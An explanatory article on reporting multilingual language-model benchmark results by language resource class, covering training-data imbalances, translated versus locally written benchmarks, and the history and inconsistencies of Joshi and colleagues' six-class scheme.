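# Reporting multilingual AI performance by language resource class

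## How language models are tested in many languages

A language model is a computer program that learns the patterns of language from a very large body of text and can then answer questions, translate, summarise or hold a conversation. People use these programs in many languages, and developers often test them in dozens and publish a single average score. To see how results differ between languages, researchers group the languages by how much data is available in each, often using the six resource classes that Joshi and colleagues drew up in 2020 or a simpler division based on them.

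### What a model learns from

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, a language model repeatedly tries to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary writing, most of it from web pages. After each attempt, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. The text needs no human annotations, so researchers call it *unlabelled data*. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on collecting web text for training, lists the size of the training set and the size of the model among the main drivers of better models.

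Some languages have far more text to collect than others. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a collection of web text in 193 languages. Here are its word counts for seven of them, with the number of English words it contains for every word in that language.

| Language | Words collected | English words per word |
|---|---|---|
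| English | 2.86 trillion | 1 |
| Russian | 541 billion | 5 |
| Spanish | 322 billion | 9 |
| Hindi | 8.6 billion | 330 |
| Swahili | 718 million | 4,000 |
| Yoruba | 43 million | 67,000 |
| Igbo | 38 million | 75,000 |

Tens of millions of people speak Igbo, most of them in south-eastern Nigeria. Its 38 million words would fill around 400 novels, which is a lot for a person and very little for a program that learns from trillions of words. Some languages have far less. For Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, the collection has 16 documents in Arabic script, about 8,400 words altogether. (The software counted words by the spaces between them, so its figures mean little for Chinese or Japanese, which do without spaces.)

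*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later and larger release of the same collection, which is also skewed toward English. The release has some 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, and English makes up about 55% of them. The text in smaller languages is often narrow in range. In up to 25 of the language datasets, many of them African, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. Pages are also sometimes assigned to the wrong language. Fluent readers who checked a sample of the Bosnian text found that most of it was Serbian.

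Whoever trains a model decides how much text in each language to include. *ÜberWeb* (2026) describes work on a training set of 20 trillion tokens, less than 8% of which was in languages other than English. Many developers do not publish their mix, so outsiders usually have to use the contents of the public web to estimate how much Igbo, for example, a model was trained on.

*Labelled data* is text or speech that people have annotated for a particular task, such as a product review marked "positive" or "negative", or a recording with its transcript. Developers use it to train models for specific jobs. Testers need it too, because a test is a set of questions labelled with the right answers. Someone who knows the language has to produce these labels, and for most languages nobody has paid for many of them. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) found that the popular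 multilingual tests of language understanding together covered only about 30 languages. A language with few labels may therefore go untested.

### What carries over from other languages

A model does not have to learn every language separately, which is much of the reason to test it in each one rather than rely on the table above. A model that has learned from English text how photosynthesis works can often answer a question about it in Portuguese, even if it has seen few Portuguese pages on the subject. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, and Bandarkar and colleagues found a significant amount of it in models trained mainly on English.

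Models' abilities carry over only partly and unevenly to languages that developers left out of training. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) took three models whose developers had disclosed their training languages and compared performance across three groups: languages deliberately included, languages left out but whose script appeared in the training text, and languages whose script was missing as well. The models kept some ability in the second group but did poorly almost throughout the third. Training on a related language may also help, as when Turkish text improves a model's Azerbaijani.

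It is hard to tell how much of this is transfer. Large web collections contain stray pages in unintended languages, so a model's training data may include some Azerbaijani. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that it is less of a concern for languages with their own script, because software recognises those reliably. Languages in one model can also interfere with each other, an effect known as the "curse of multilinguality".

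Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so a model's ability in Igbo should benefit somewhat from text in English and every other language written in that alphabet, but word counts don't show how much. A 75,000-fold difference in text does not produce an equal difference in ability, and the only way to measure the difference in ability is to give the model questions in Igbo.

### Benchmarks, accuracy and chance

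A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare models. Many multilingual benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which a program can mark in any language without a human reader who knows it. Bandarkar and colleagues also chose this format because it makes the comparison between languages fairer. The main alternative is to have the model copy the answer out of a passage, and marking such answers is more sensitive to how a language builds its words.

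The usual score is *accuracy*, the share of questions the model gets right. A model that answers 630 of 900 questions correctly has an accuracy of 70%.

Accuracy does not start from zero, though. On a question with four options, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time, so the *chance level* is 25%. This changes how one should read low scores. Suppose, as a rough picture, that a model really has the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses at the rest. Then:

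accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a *k* of about 73%, while an accuracy of 40%, half as high, corresponds to a *k* of only 20%. This calculation assumes that a model either has the answer or guesses. Real models can also rule out one option and choose among the others, but the correction is still in the right direction, since scores a little above 25% represent much less ability than they seem to.

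Chance also makes low scores harder to interpret. On a four-choice test with 900 questions, guessing would score between roughly 22% and 28% in 95% of runs, so a score of 27% is no evidence that a model understands the language. With 14,000 questions, that range narrows to within one percentage point of 25%.

Models can also score below 25%, the score expected from guessing. Testers normally show the model a few solved examples, often five, and then use a program to search its reply for the letter of an answer. If the program finds no answer in the expected form, it marks the reply wrong. Romanou and colleagues saw models score below chance in some languages, probably for this reason. They also noticed that in certain languages a model tended to explain itself at length before answering, so cutting replies short would lose correct answers in those languages and hardly any in others. A low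 score in a language can therefore be partly due to how the tester ran the test.

### Translating questions or collecting them

Researchers can build a multilingual benchmark in two ways. They can translate English questions, either newly written or taken from an existing test, or they can collect questions that people wrote in each language for their own purposes.

A large advantage of translating a test is that every language gets the same questions. If a model scores 85% in English and 60% in another language, the 25-point gap cannot come from one exam being harder, provided the translation is sound. Belebele, a translated reading comprehension test, has the same 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages in each of 122 language variants. Bandarkar and colleagues had people translate every question and answer without machine translation, and had a second person proofread the result.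 They also checked that the questions could not be answered by a shortcut. A simple program that used only which words occurred, ignoring their order, scored 28% at best.

Global-MMLU is a translated test of knowledge in 42 languages, including Igbo. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (*Global MMLU*, 2024) made it from MMLU, a widely used English set of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.

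Human translation on that scale is expensive, and Singh and colleagues could afford it only for some languages. They first ran all the questions through Google Translate. Paid professionals then corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions. For ten more languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, they used professional translations that OpenAI had already released. Volunteers worked on another eleven, each of which needed at least 50 human-translated questions to qualify. The remaining sixteen languages have only machine translations. Igbo is one of them, so a wrong answer in Igbo may reflect a bad translation.

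Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original. Singh and colleagues had annotators review 2,850 of the English questions, and the annotators marked 28% as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among the questions that require knowledge of geography, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. Among the cultural labels, 86.5% were for Western culture and 1.1% for African cultures. MMLU has whole subjects on American history and government, and its questions on moral judgement specify the moral standards of the United States. A student in Enugu could read such a question in flawless Igbo and still have little reason to know the answer. Global-MMLU labels the annotated questions as "culturally sensitive" or "culturally agnostic" so that testers can report results for the two groups separately.

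Locally written questions avoid the problem. INCLUDE is a collection of 197,243 multiple-choice questions from real exams in 44 languages and 52 countries, among them school-leaving exams, medical and legal licensing exams and driving tests. A legal question in Greek is therefore about the law that applies in Greece, which is presumably the law a Greek user wants to know about.

INCLUDE's scores are not directly comparable across languages. No question in the Greek set has a counterpart in the Korean set, and nobody has established that the exams are equally hard. The mix of subjects also varies. In the shorter version that Romanou and colleagues recommend for testing many languages together, which has at most 550 questions per language, the Basque questions all come from professional exams, while the Kazakh ones cover the humanities, social science and general knowledge. If a model scores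 higher in Kazakh than in Basque, it may be better at Kazakh, or the Basque exams may be harder. Neither Igbo nor English is among the 44 languages, so INCLUDE cannot show how far performance in a language trails performance in English.

I would not call either method the better one in general; they answer different questions.

Translated tests are suited to measuring how much ability a model loses between English and another language, while locally written tests are suited to finding out whether the model is useful to local speakers of that language.

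The fourth test, FLORES, measures translation. It began in 2019 with Nepali and Sinhala. According to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), the next version had 3,001 English sentences that professionals translated into 101 languages. The test is now called FLORES+ and covers more than 200 languages. Belebele takes its reading passages from FLORES. Under the rules for adding a language, set out in *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task* (Dale, Burchell and colleagues, 2025), contributors may not correct machine output or even consult it.

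To score a model on FLORES, a program compares the model's translation with a human one and counts how many short sequences of letters or words the two share. A score of 40 does not mean 40% accuracy, and there is no 25% chance level to subtract, as there is on a four-option multiple-choice test. The score also depends on which variety of the language the human translator used. Ali, Mateus and Mangue (2026), in *Measuring the Cost of Variety Conflation in Multilingual MT Evaluation*, point out that FLORES+ had a reference translation for the Tsonga of South Africa but none for Xichangana, its close relative in Mozambique, although the two share a language code. Where the South African text has *swa*, a Mozambican writes *sva*, and a program that counts matching letters treats the difference as an error.

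Global-MMLU measures a model's accuracy in each of 42 languages, including Igbo. A developer can publish the average as the model's multilingual score, but a speaker of Igbo can't work out from that average how accurate the model is in Igbo.

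## The six language classes of Joshi and colleagues

A tester who wants to break up an average over 42 languages needs a rule for grouping them. Researchers commonly use the one from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds software for handling human language. Joshi and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, wanted to know which languages their field studied and which it ignored, not to grade language models. As a first step, they sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by the data available for each.

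Joshi and colleagues open by comparing Dutch, which has about 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which has about 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. Two large catalogues of language data listed 69 items that included Dutch and 2 that included Somali. The paper uses the same two counts, Wikipedia articles and catalogue entries, to assign every language on its list to a class.

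### Counting pages and datasets

Joshi and colleagues use the number of Wikipedia pages in a language as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled data it has. This was a natural choice in 2020, because Google's mBERT, one of the most popular multilingual models at the time, was trained on Wikipedia text. The page count is also free and easy to look up.

For labelled data, Joshi and colleagues counted the datasets listed for each language in the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) catalogue and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA) map. They knew of broader collections, such as PanLex, a database of words in a very wide range of languages, but chose these two for practical reasons and because their datasets have established quality and earlier research had used them.

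Each dataset counts as one, whatever its size, so a corpus of ten million translated sentences adds as much to a language's score as a corpus of ten thousand. Dataset sizes are hard to add up because they come in different units, such as hours for speech and sentence pairs for translation. A competitive translation system also needs millions of examples, while a question-answering system can do well with about 100,000. A total would therefore mostly reflect which tasks people had worked on. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that each dataset represents a certain amount of effort on behalf of the language, which is surely only roughly true.

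They then plotted every language as a point, with unlabelled data on one axis and labelled data on the other, and drew curves around groups of points. They report "a set of distinct partitions" in this plot. The text gives no numerical cut-offs, so a reader can't tell how many Wikipedia pages move a language out of class 0, or how many datasets separate class 2 from class 1. It also doesn't describe a statistical test of whether the groups are separate. Anyone who wants to add a language or repeat the exercise with newer counts has to decide again where the boundaries are.

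### The six classes

The table below has three of the authors' example languages for each class. The shares are calculated from the numbers of languages.

| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Share of the list | Speakers, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 2,191 | 88.2% | 1.2 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 8.9% | 30 million |
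| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 0.8% | 5.7 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1% | 1.8 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean, Dutch | 18 | 0.7% | 2.2 billion |
| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 0.3% | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 languages have virtually no labelled or unlabelled data, and Joshi and colleagues call lifting them into the digital world a "probably impossible effort". Class 1 languages have some unlabelled text but almost no labelled data. Class 2 languages have a small set of labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong presence on the web, but a shortage of labelled data holds them back. Class 4 languages have about as much unlabelled text as those in class 5 but fewer labelled datasets. The seven languages in class 5, called the Winners, have plenty of both.

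The steps between classes 0 to 5 reflect different kinds of data. A language moves from class 1 to class 2 mainly by acquiring labelled datasets, while class 3 differs from class 2 mainly in the amount of plain text. Present-day language models learn mostly from plain text, so the difference between classes 1 and 2 may matter less for them than the difference between classes 2 and 3.

The speaker totals for classes 1 and 2 can't be right. Joshi and colleagues put Amharic in class 2 with 22 million speakers, about four times their total for the whole class. They give class 1 a total of 30 million speakers, but it includes Telugu, a language of southern India. Telugu had 81.1 million native speakers in the 2011 census, according to the language table in *IndicTrans2* (2023), a paper on machine translation for Indian languages.

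The percentage column in one version of the class table has a similar fault. It puts 5.49% of all languages in class 1 and 4.42% in class 3, which would be about 136 and 110 languages instead of 222 and 28. Perhaps both columns date from an earlier grouping. Other researchers have copied the percentages. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), for example, repeats 5.49% for class 1 and 0.36% for class 2. The language counts are safer to cite.

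Most of the world's languages have no class. Glottolog's *About Languoids* (2026), a page of a reference catalogue that linguists maintain, counts 7,674 spoken first languages. Joshi and colleagues list 2,485 entries, about a third of that number, and some of them are dialects or second names for languages already on the list. Having no class is different from being in class 0, which means that somebody looked for data and found almost none. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), which describes a speech collection in 37 languages, marks this difference by printing a dash for any language missing from the 2020 list.

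### What Joshi and colleagues found with the classes

Their main question was which languages researchers write about. For each of eleven venues, most of them conferences, they ranked the languages by how many papers mentioned them. They then gave each class a score, which for a class of *n* languages with ranks *r*₁ to *r*ₙ is:

score = *n* / (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ)

The score for each class is the harmonic mean of its languages' ranks, a kind of average in which the best-placed languages weigh most. A low score means that papers mention the class often. At the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the scores were 3 for class 5, 20 for class 4, 63 for class 3, 157 for class 2, 372 for class 1 and 725 for class 0. The seven languages in class 5, the Winners, would have scored 2.7 if they had held the first seven places, so they must have come close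 to doing so. Smaller languages ranked higher at LREC, a conference devoted to language resources, where class 2 scored 104.

The scores follow the full order of the classes in ten of the eleven venues. The exception is SemEval, a series of competitions on specific language tasks, where class 1 had a worse score than class 0. Much of this agreement is to be expected, because researchers who create a labelled dataset usually publish a paper about it, so catalogue entries and conference mentions partly record the same work.

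Joshi and colleagues also asked what kinds of grammar the field was missing. They used the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database that describes 2,679 languages by 192 features. Each feature is divided into categories, 1,139 in total. The order of verb and object, for example, has categories that include verb first and object first. Joshi and colleagues found that 549 categories, almost half, occur in languages of classes 0 to 2 but in no language of classes 3 to 5. The missing categories tend to be rare. One of the most affected features, multiple negation in languages with subject–verb–object order, applies to only 38 languages, including Wolof and Icelandic. No category was missing for the order of verb and object.

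The count of 549 is high partly because classes 0 to 2 have 2,432 languages and classes 3 to 5 have only 53. Even 53 languages drawn at random would lack many categories found among the other 2,432. Still, the finding shows that developers who test only in data-rich languages will never encounter much of the grammar that people use.

To see whether this harms performance, Joshi and colleagues looked up error rates from a 2019 experiment by Artetxe and Schwenk, in which software matched English sentences with their translations in other languages.

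| Language | Class | Grammatical categories missing from classes 3 to 5 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2 | 9 | 60.71% |
| Swahili | 2 | 8 | 45.64% |
| Breton | 1 | 7 | 83.50% |
| Kabyle | 1 | 8 | 39.10% |

The error rate was 7.8% for Arabic, which is a Semitic language like Amharic but has none of the missing categories. Joshi and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that neglected grammar makes a language harder for software to handle. They may be right, but Arabic also has far more data than Amharic, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. Kabyle doesn't fit any simple account, since it is in a lower class than Amharic and Swahili but had fewer errors than either. The systems are seven years old, so the figures describe performance when Joshi and colleagues made the classes, not current performance.

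To study the researchers themselves, Joshi and colleagues trained a small neural network on paper titles and abstracts so that researchers, languages and conferences with similar vocabulary ended up close together. For each language, they took the ten nearest researchers and scored the language by how high it ranked among those researchers' own nearest languages. A score near 1 means the language has a dedicated group of specialists. Japanese, Mandarin, Turkish and Hindi all scored above 0.75. Igbo, despite its many speakers, scored 0.13, and Burmese scored 0.02. Class 0 had the highest average of the six classes, which Joshi and colleagues read as a hopeful sign that some very small languages have research groups working on nothing else.

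### Rebuilding the list in 2022

Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, found that the 2020 list includes Sri Lanka's most widely spoken language twice, as "Sinhala" in class 0 and "Sinhalese" in class 1. Sinhala is the name of the language, and Sinhalese is the name of the people. The list therefore divided the language's data between two entries. Slovene, the national language of Slovenia, is also in class 0, which looks like a similar error.

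They therefore built a new list of languages from *Ethnologue*, a reference work on the world's languages, and merged its 7,139 entries, some of which are dialects, into 6,420 languages. They also measured unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia articles instead of pages, because pages include user profiles and editors' discussions. They considered using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but its statistics covered only 160 languages, while Wikipedia existed in 318.

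Ranathunga and de Silva then sorted the languages twice. The first time they used labelled datasets from LDC and ELRA, as in 2020. The second time they added Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish datasets and models. Adding it made sense because many datasets in LDC and ELRA cost money and few researchers publish there. In their survey of 81 researchers, Hugging Face was the most popular public repository, and LDC and ELRA were well down the list. Even together, the public repositories hold only a small part of the existing datasets. Of 56 papers at LREC in 2022 that presented new datasets, only five had their datasets in a public repository.

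| Class | 2020 list | 2022, LDC and ELRA | 2022, with Hugging Face added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,191 | 6,134 | 6,134 |
| 1 | 222 | 210 | 130 |
| 2 | 19 | 22 | 97 |
| 3 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| 4 | 18 | 18 | 22 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The longer list of languages added almost 4,000 to class 0 and changed little else. Adding one more repository moved 87 languages, 84 of them upward. Of the 87, 73 moved from class 1 to class 2, including Igbo, Somali, Sinhala, Telugu, Gujarati and Javanese. Class 2 more than quadrupled as a result. A few languages rose further, with Welsh moving from class 1 to class 3 and Azerbaijani from class 1 to class 4.

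None of these 87 languages gained a Wikipedia article between the two sortings. Azerbaijani rose three classes because the second sorting used another catalogue. Igbo also rose because the second sorting counted labelled datasets that the first had missed, which doesn't mean that a language model now has more Igbo text to learn from.

Three languages dropped a class: Afrikaans and Bosnian from 3 to 2, and Croatian from 4 to 3. An extra source can only add to a language's datasets, so the class boundaries must have moved up. A language's class therefore depends partly on how much data other languages have. Ranathunga and de Silva warn against relying on a hard classification that draws on only some of the repositories, and this applies to their own version too.

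### Testing the borders

Two later studies offer evidence on whether the classes mark real divisions. The first, *Shoulders of Giants* (Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues, 2024), counted the datasets and language models on Hugging Face for each language and took the median in each class of the 2022 list.

| Class | Median number of datasets | Median number of language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
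| 1 | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | 53 | 171.5 |
| 3 | 147.5 | 443.5 |
| 4 | 246 | 881 |
| 5 | 657 | 2,601 |

Ranathunga and colleagues see the jumps between neighbouring classes as support for the borders. The jumps show that the classes are in the right order, and the rise from 3 models to 171.5 between classes 1 and 2 is striking. Still, the dataset counts are a weak test, because the 2022 borders already depended on datasets from the same website. The jumps also can't show that there are six separate groups. If a thousand people were lined up by height and the line were cut into six, each group would have a clearly different median height, even with no gap anywhere in the line. If the borders fell in natural gaps, few languages would be near them, and medians don't show how many are.

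The most recent check is by Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) at the University of Zurich, in *ABAQUS*. They scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 rather than recomputing the classes. The score combines six factors: inclusion in large text collections, in language models and in benchmarks; the number of grammars and of dictionaries; and the availability of translated text. They could compare score with class for the 1,882 languages that also appear on the 2020 list.

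The order held up well after six years. The median score was 7.7 in class 0 and 95.7 in class 5. In 96.2% of pairs of languages from different classes, the language in the higher class had the higher score. That percentage is less impressive than it sounds because class 0 is so large that about 97% of all such pairs on the full 2020 list include a class 0 language. If the 1,882 languages have a similar mix, the figure mostly measures how well class 0 separates from the other classes, and it could be just as high with classes 1 to 5 badly out of order.

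Massoud and Ahmadi also found that the classes account for 61% of the variance in their scores. The other 39% comes from differences between languages within a class. Class 0 is the most mixed, with scores from 0 to 60. About 12% of its languages have nothing that the index counts, 41% have only grammars or dictionaries, and 47% have at least one digital resource. Many of these languages have probably gained a digital presence since 2020 through very broad web collections such as FineWeb2, which by the authors' count covers 1,871 languages. But the index counts only whether a collection includes a language, so a handful of pages adds as much to a language's score as billions would. A class 0 language with a respectable score may therefore still have very little text.

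### One language, several classes

The 2022 list seems to be the latest full recomputation of the classes. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes a different revision, which would replace the size of a language's Wikipedia with the size of its Common Crawl text. It argues that Wikipedia is often a poor guide to how much text exists. mBERT was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia, while the later XLM-R was trained on 2.4 terabytes from Common Crawl. The change would bring the classes closer to the data developers now use, but Common Crawl covers fewer languages, which deterred Ranathunga and de Silva.

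Several versions of the classification are in use, and even Joshi and colleagues' own versions differ. A figure in their paper labels Bengali, which has 97.2 million native speakers in India alone, as class 3. Their slides for a 2020 talk about the same paper put it in class 4, together with Hindi. The language table in *IndicTrans2*, which cites the 2020 paper for its classes, puts both languages in class 5.

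The table below compares the versions, with a dash where a source gives no class for the language.

| Language | Joshi and colleagues, paper and list | Joshi and colleagues, talk | Ranathunga and de Silva, with Hugging Face | *IndicTrans2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assamese | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bengali | 3 | 4 | – | 5 |
| Hindi | 4 | 4 | – | 5 |
| Indonesian | 3 | – | 4 | – |
| Sinhala | 0 (as "Sinhalese": 1) | – | 2 | – |
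| Telugu | 1 | – | 2 | 4 |

Arabic also appears in two classes. Massoud and Ahmadi name it as one of the seven Winners (class 5), but the slides list it in class 4.

Some of these differences have an obvious cause, such as the extra repository that moved Indonesian from class 3 to class 4, but others don't. *IndicTrans2* puts Telugu in class 4, though no version by Joshi and colleagues or by Ranathunga and de Silva does. Whoever compiled its table may have applied the class descriptions afresh to 2023 data. Nobody can say this was wrong, because there are no published cut-offs.

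Papers from 2026 still use different lists. *OpenBibleTTS* puts Telugu in class 1, as the 2020 list does. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), on fitting language models to the values of different communities, follows the 2022 revision in putting Indonesian in class 4. Ranathunga and colleagues mix the lists within one table, which reprints the 2020 class sizes but gives Ukrainian as an example of class 4, where it was first placed in 2022.

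Citing the 2020 paper is therefore not enough to identify the languages in a class. Testers who report scores by class, or by tiers merged from the classes, need to publish the membership list they used. Depending on the list, a model's Telugu score could count toward the result for class 1, alongside Cherokee and Fijian, or class 4, alongside Russian and Korean.

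## What "low-resource" means and where the classes mislead

A resource class records how many datasets two catalogues listed for a language, and roughly how many Wikipedia pages it had, as of 2020. "Low-resource" is a looser term, though researchers often treat it as another name for the lower classes. Adelani, in *Natural language processing for African languages*, applies it to classes 0 to 3, which include Indonesian and Hebrew. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of research on Nigerian languages, links the term mainly to a shortage of translated text and notes that the field has no agreed definition.

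Massoud and Ahmadi found 22,504 papers that name a language in their title or abstract in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. About a fifth of those papers describe a language as low-resource or something similar. The label covers 1,073 languages, whose speakers number from a few hundred to over a billion. In *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks*, Keet and Khumalo (2023) repeat another researcher's complaint that even Chinese, Japanese and Dutch have been called low-resourced in papers on one task or another.

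### What a class leaves out

A class number is more precise than "low-resource", but languages in the same class can still differ widely in number of speakers and in software support. Gujarati and Gorontalo, a language of Indonesia, are both in class 1 on the 2020 list, but Gujarati has 56 million native speakers and Gorontalo about 1 million. When Ranathunga and de Silva checked, Google Translate, Facebook and the main multilingual models of the time all covered Gujarati, and none covered Gorontalo.

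A language can be in a low class without dying out. Greenlandic is in class 1, but it is the official language of Greenland, and schools there teach in it. *Ethnologue* rates its vitality as "institutional", the strongest rating. Still, Ranathunga and de Silva found that every extinct language and most endangered ones fall into class 0.

People also use the class as a stand-in for a language's share of a particular model's training data, which can mislead. The 2020 list has Sinhala, under that name, in class 0, yet XLM-R's training text included it. Languages in the same class can also differ in whether a model was trained on them. Of the 97 languages that Ranathunga and de Silva put in class 2 after adding Hugging Face as a data source, 43 were in XLM-R or mBERT and 54 were in neither.

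A language can be in a higher class than another and still have less text on the web. Wolof, a language of Senegal, is in class 2 and Somali is in class 1, but CC100-XL, a large collection of web text, has only 30 megabytes of Wolof and 1,560 of Somali.

A low class doesn't mean that a language has no software or specialists. Warlpiri, an Australian language in class 0, has a program called Kirrkirr for exploring its dictionary. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation system from Meta that supports more than 1,600 languages. The 2020 list has only 294 languages above class 0, so at least 1,300 of Meta's languages must be in class 0 or missing from the list. Support doesn't guarantee quality, and Alastruey and colleagues count only a little over 400 languages that models now understand sufficiently well. Still, the system provides some translation for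 languages in which Joshi and colleagues thought progress "probably impossible".

Sinhala has specialists, but a count of catalogued datasets will mostly miss their work. Ranathunga and de Silva searched Google Scholar for "Sinhala" together with "natural language processing" and got 1,130 results, compared with 100 papers on Sinhala in the ACL Anthology. Some of the 1,130 will be false matches, but many researchers evidently work on Sinhala and publish elsewhere. In one survey, only about 11% of the Sinhala papers came with a public dataset. Two groups separately started a Sinhala WordNet, a database of word meanings, but neither finished it.

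### Cebuano, Naija and Hindi in Latin letters

Joshi and colleagues give Cebuano, a language of the central and southern Philippines, as one of their five examples of class 3. They credit the languages in this class with a thriving cultural community online. In November 2026, the Cebuano Wikipedia had 6.1 million articles, more than any edition except the English one, but only 245 active users.

Bots created nearly all of those articles. Most came from Lsjbot, Sverker Johansson's program for generating entries on living things and geographical features. Tagalog is the basis of the national language of the Philippines, but its Wikipedia, which depends more on human writers, had about 51,000 articles. That is fewer than the 59,000 in Volapük, a language invented in the nineteenth century.

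Without published cut-offs, nobody can say which class Cebuano would be in if the bot had never run. Counting articles instead of pages, as Ranathunga and de Silva did, wouldn't help, because the bot writes articles. Measuring in megabytes would help only a little, because formulaic text takes up space too, and a model presumably learns little Cebuano from the same few sentences about thousands of rivers.

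Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin, has the opposite problem. About 8 million people speak it as a first language and 121 million speak it in all, more than speak Hausa or Yoruba. Adelani's table lists no Wikipedia text for it and puts it in class 0, along with languages that have a few hundred speakers. Yet written Naija exists, and the BBC publishes news in it. Using web text instead of Wikipedia doesn't solve the problem, since CC100-XL has no separate figure for Naija. One likely reason is that Naija shares much of its vocabulary with English, so software that sorts web pages by language can easily mistake one for the other.

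The 2020 list gives no class to Hindi written in Latin letters, because it classifies languages and not ways of writing them. Many Hindi speakers type this way on their phones, and the Belebele reading test includes it as a separate variant. A tester who puts romanised Hindi in class 4 with ordinary Hindi assumes that text is equally plentiful in both scripts, while leaving it out drops a form of writing that people use every day. Massoud and Ahmadi's newer index doesn't solve this, because they removed the script labels before matching their sources to languages.

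A language's class may not fit its dialects. Massoud and Ahmadi count Arabic among the Winners but also cite work that describes Arabic dialects as low-resourced. Both can be right, because most written Arabic is in the standard language, which differs a good deal from what people speak at home in Morocco or Iraq. A large amount of Arabic text may therefore be of limited use to someone who writes as they speak.

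### Several shortages under one label

In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues studied what researchers mean by "low-resource". They searched language and speech processing conferences for papers with "low-resource" or "under-resource" in the title or abstract, and found 868. About 27% were on tasks or subject areas with little labelled data, a shortage that can also occur in English. Another 12% simulated a shortage, for instance by using only a small part of the data for a well-supported language. They set both groups aside and read 150 papers on languages that were themselves short of resources.

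The reasons these papers gave fall into four groups. The first is social and political, such as a government that doesn't use the language or a community too poor to pay for data collection. The second concerns people and access: few speakers, few linguists, or few speakers with a computer. The third covers existing resources, including grammars, datasets and software. The fourth is agency, or how much say speakers have in what developers build for them. The most common single criterion was a lack of labelled data, at 39.8%.

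Languages in the same class can differ widely in number of speakers, endangerment and digital support. Cherokee and Greenlandic are both in class 1. Around 2,000 of the 300,000 Cherokee people speak Cherokee, and *Ethnologue* rates it as endangered, but it has better digital support than Greenlandic, which has about 50,000 speakers. Collecting more text would probably be useful for Greenlandic, but it would do little for Cherokee, which mainly needs children to learn it.

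There is a similar contrast in class 0. Warlpiri is stable and has four times as many speakers as Numma-guhooni, an endangered language of Kenya. (The 2020 list calls Numma-guhooni "Dahalo", a name that Nigatu and colleagues avoid because there is evidence that it is derogatory.)

This is a good objection to the term "low-resource" but a weaker one to the classes. Nigatu and colleagues want researchers to name the shortage they mean, and they suggest terms such as "politically-disadvantaged" and "expert-constrained". For a shortage of data, they recommend the terms Class 0 to Class 5. A tester who writes "class 1" instead of "low-resource" has therefore done much of what they ask, as long as the tester doesn't also treat the class as a measure of the language's general condition.

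### Measuring web text instead of Wikipedia

Adelani objects to using Wikipedia to measure unlabelled data, and would instead sort languages by how much text they have in CC100-XL, a dataset filtered from Common Crawl.

A language with more than 50 gigabytes of data is in class 5, and one with 5 to 50 gigabytes is in class 4. Class 3 starts at 500 megabytes and class 2 at 50 megabytes. Class 1 requires more than 5 megabytes or a Wikipedia in the language. All other languages are in class 0. Thirty languages in Adelani's table have a class from 2020, and eight of them change class under these rules.

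| Language | Wikipedia text (MB) | Web text (MB) | 2020 class | Class by web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 43.8 | 3,190 | 2 | 3 |
| Somali | 10.7 | 1,560 | 1 | 3 |
| Amharic | 17.5 | 850 | 2 | 3 |
| Malagasy | 48.7 | 380 | 1 | 2 |
| Oromo | 2.2 | 90 | 1 | 2 |
| Igbo | 3.8 | 60 | 1 | 2 |
| Wolof | 2.9 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Setswana | 1.3 | 30 | 2 | 1 |

Malagasy has the largest Wikipedia of the eight but only about an eighth as much web text as Swahili. The web figures are surely the better guide to what a language model could have learned from. The rule also has published cut-offs, so others can apply it to languages that Adelani didn't cover.

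The new rule does change what a class means, however. It doesn't count labelled data, which accounts for most of the difference between classes 4 and 5 in the 2020 scheme. Wolof dropped to class 1 because its labelled datasets no longer count, not because it lost any.

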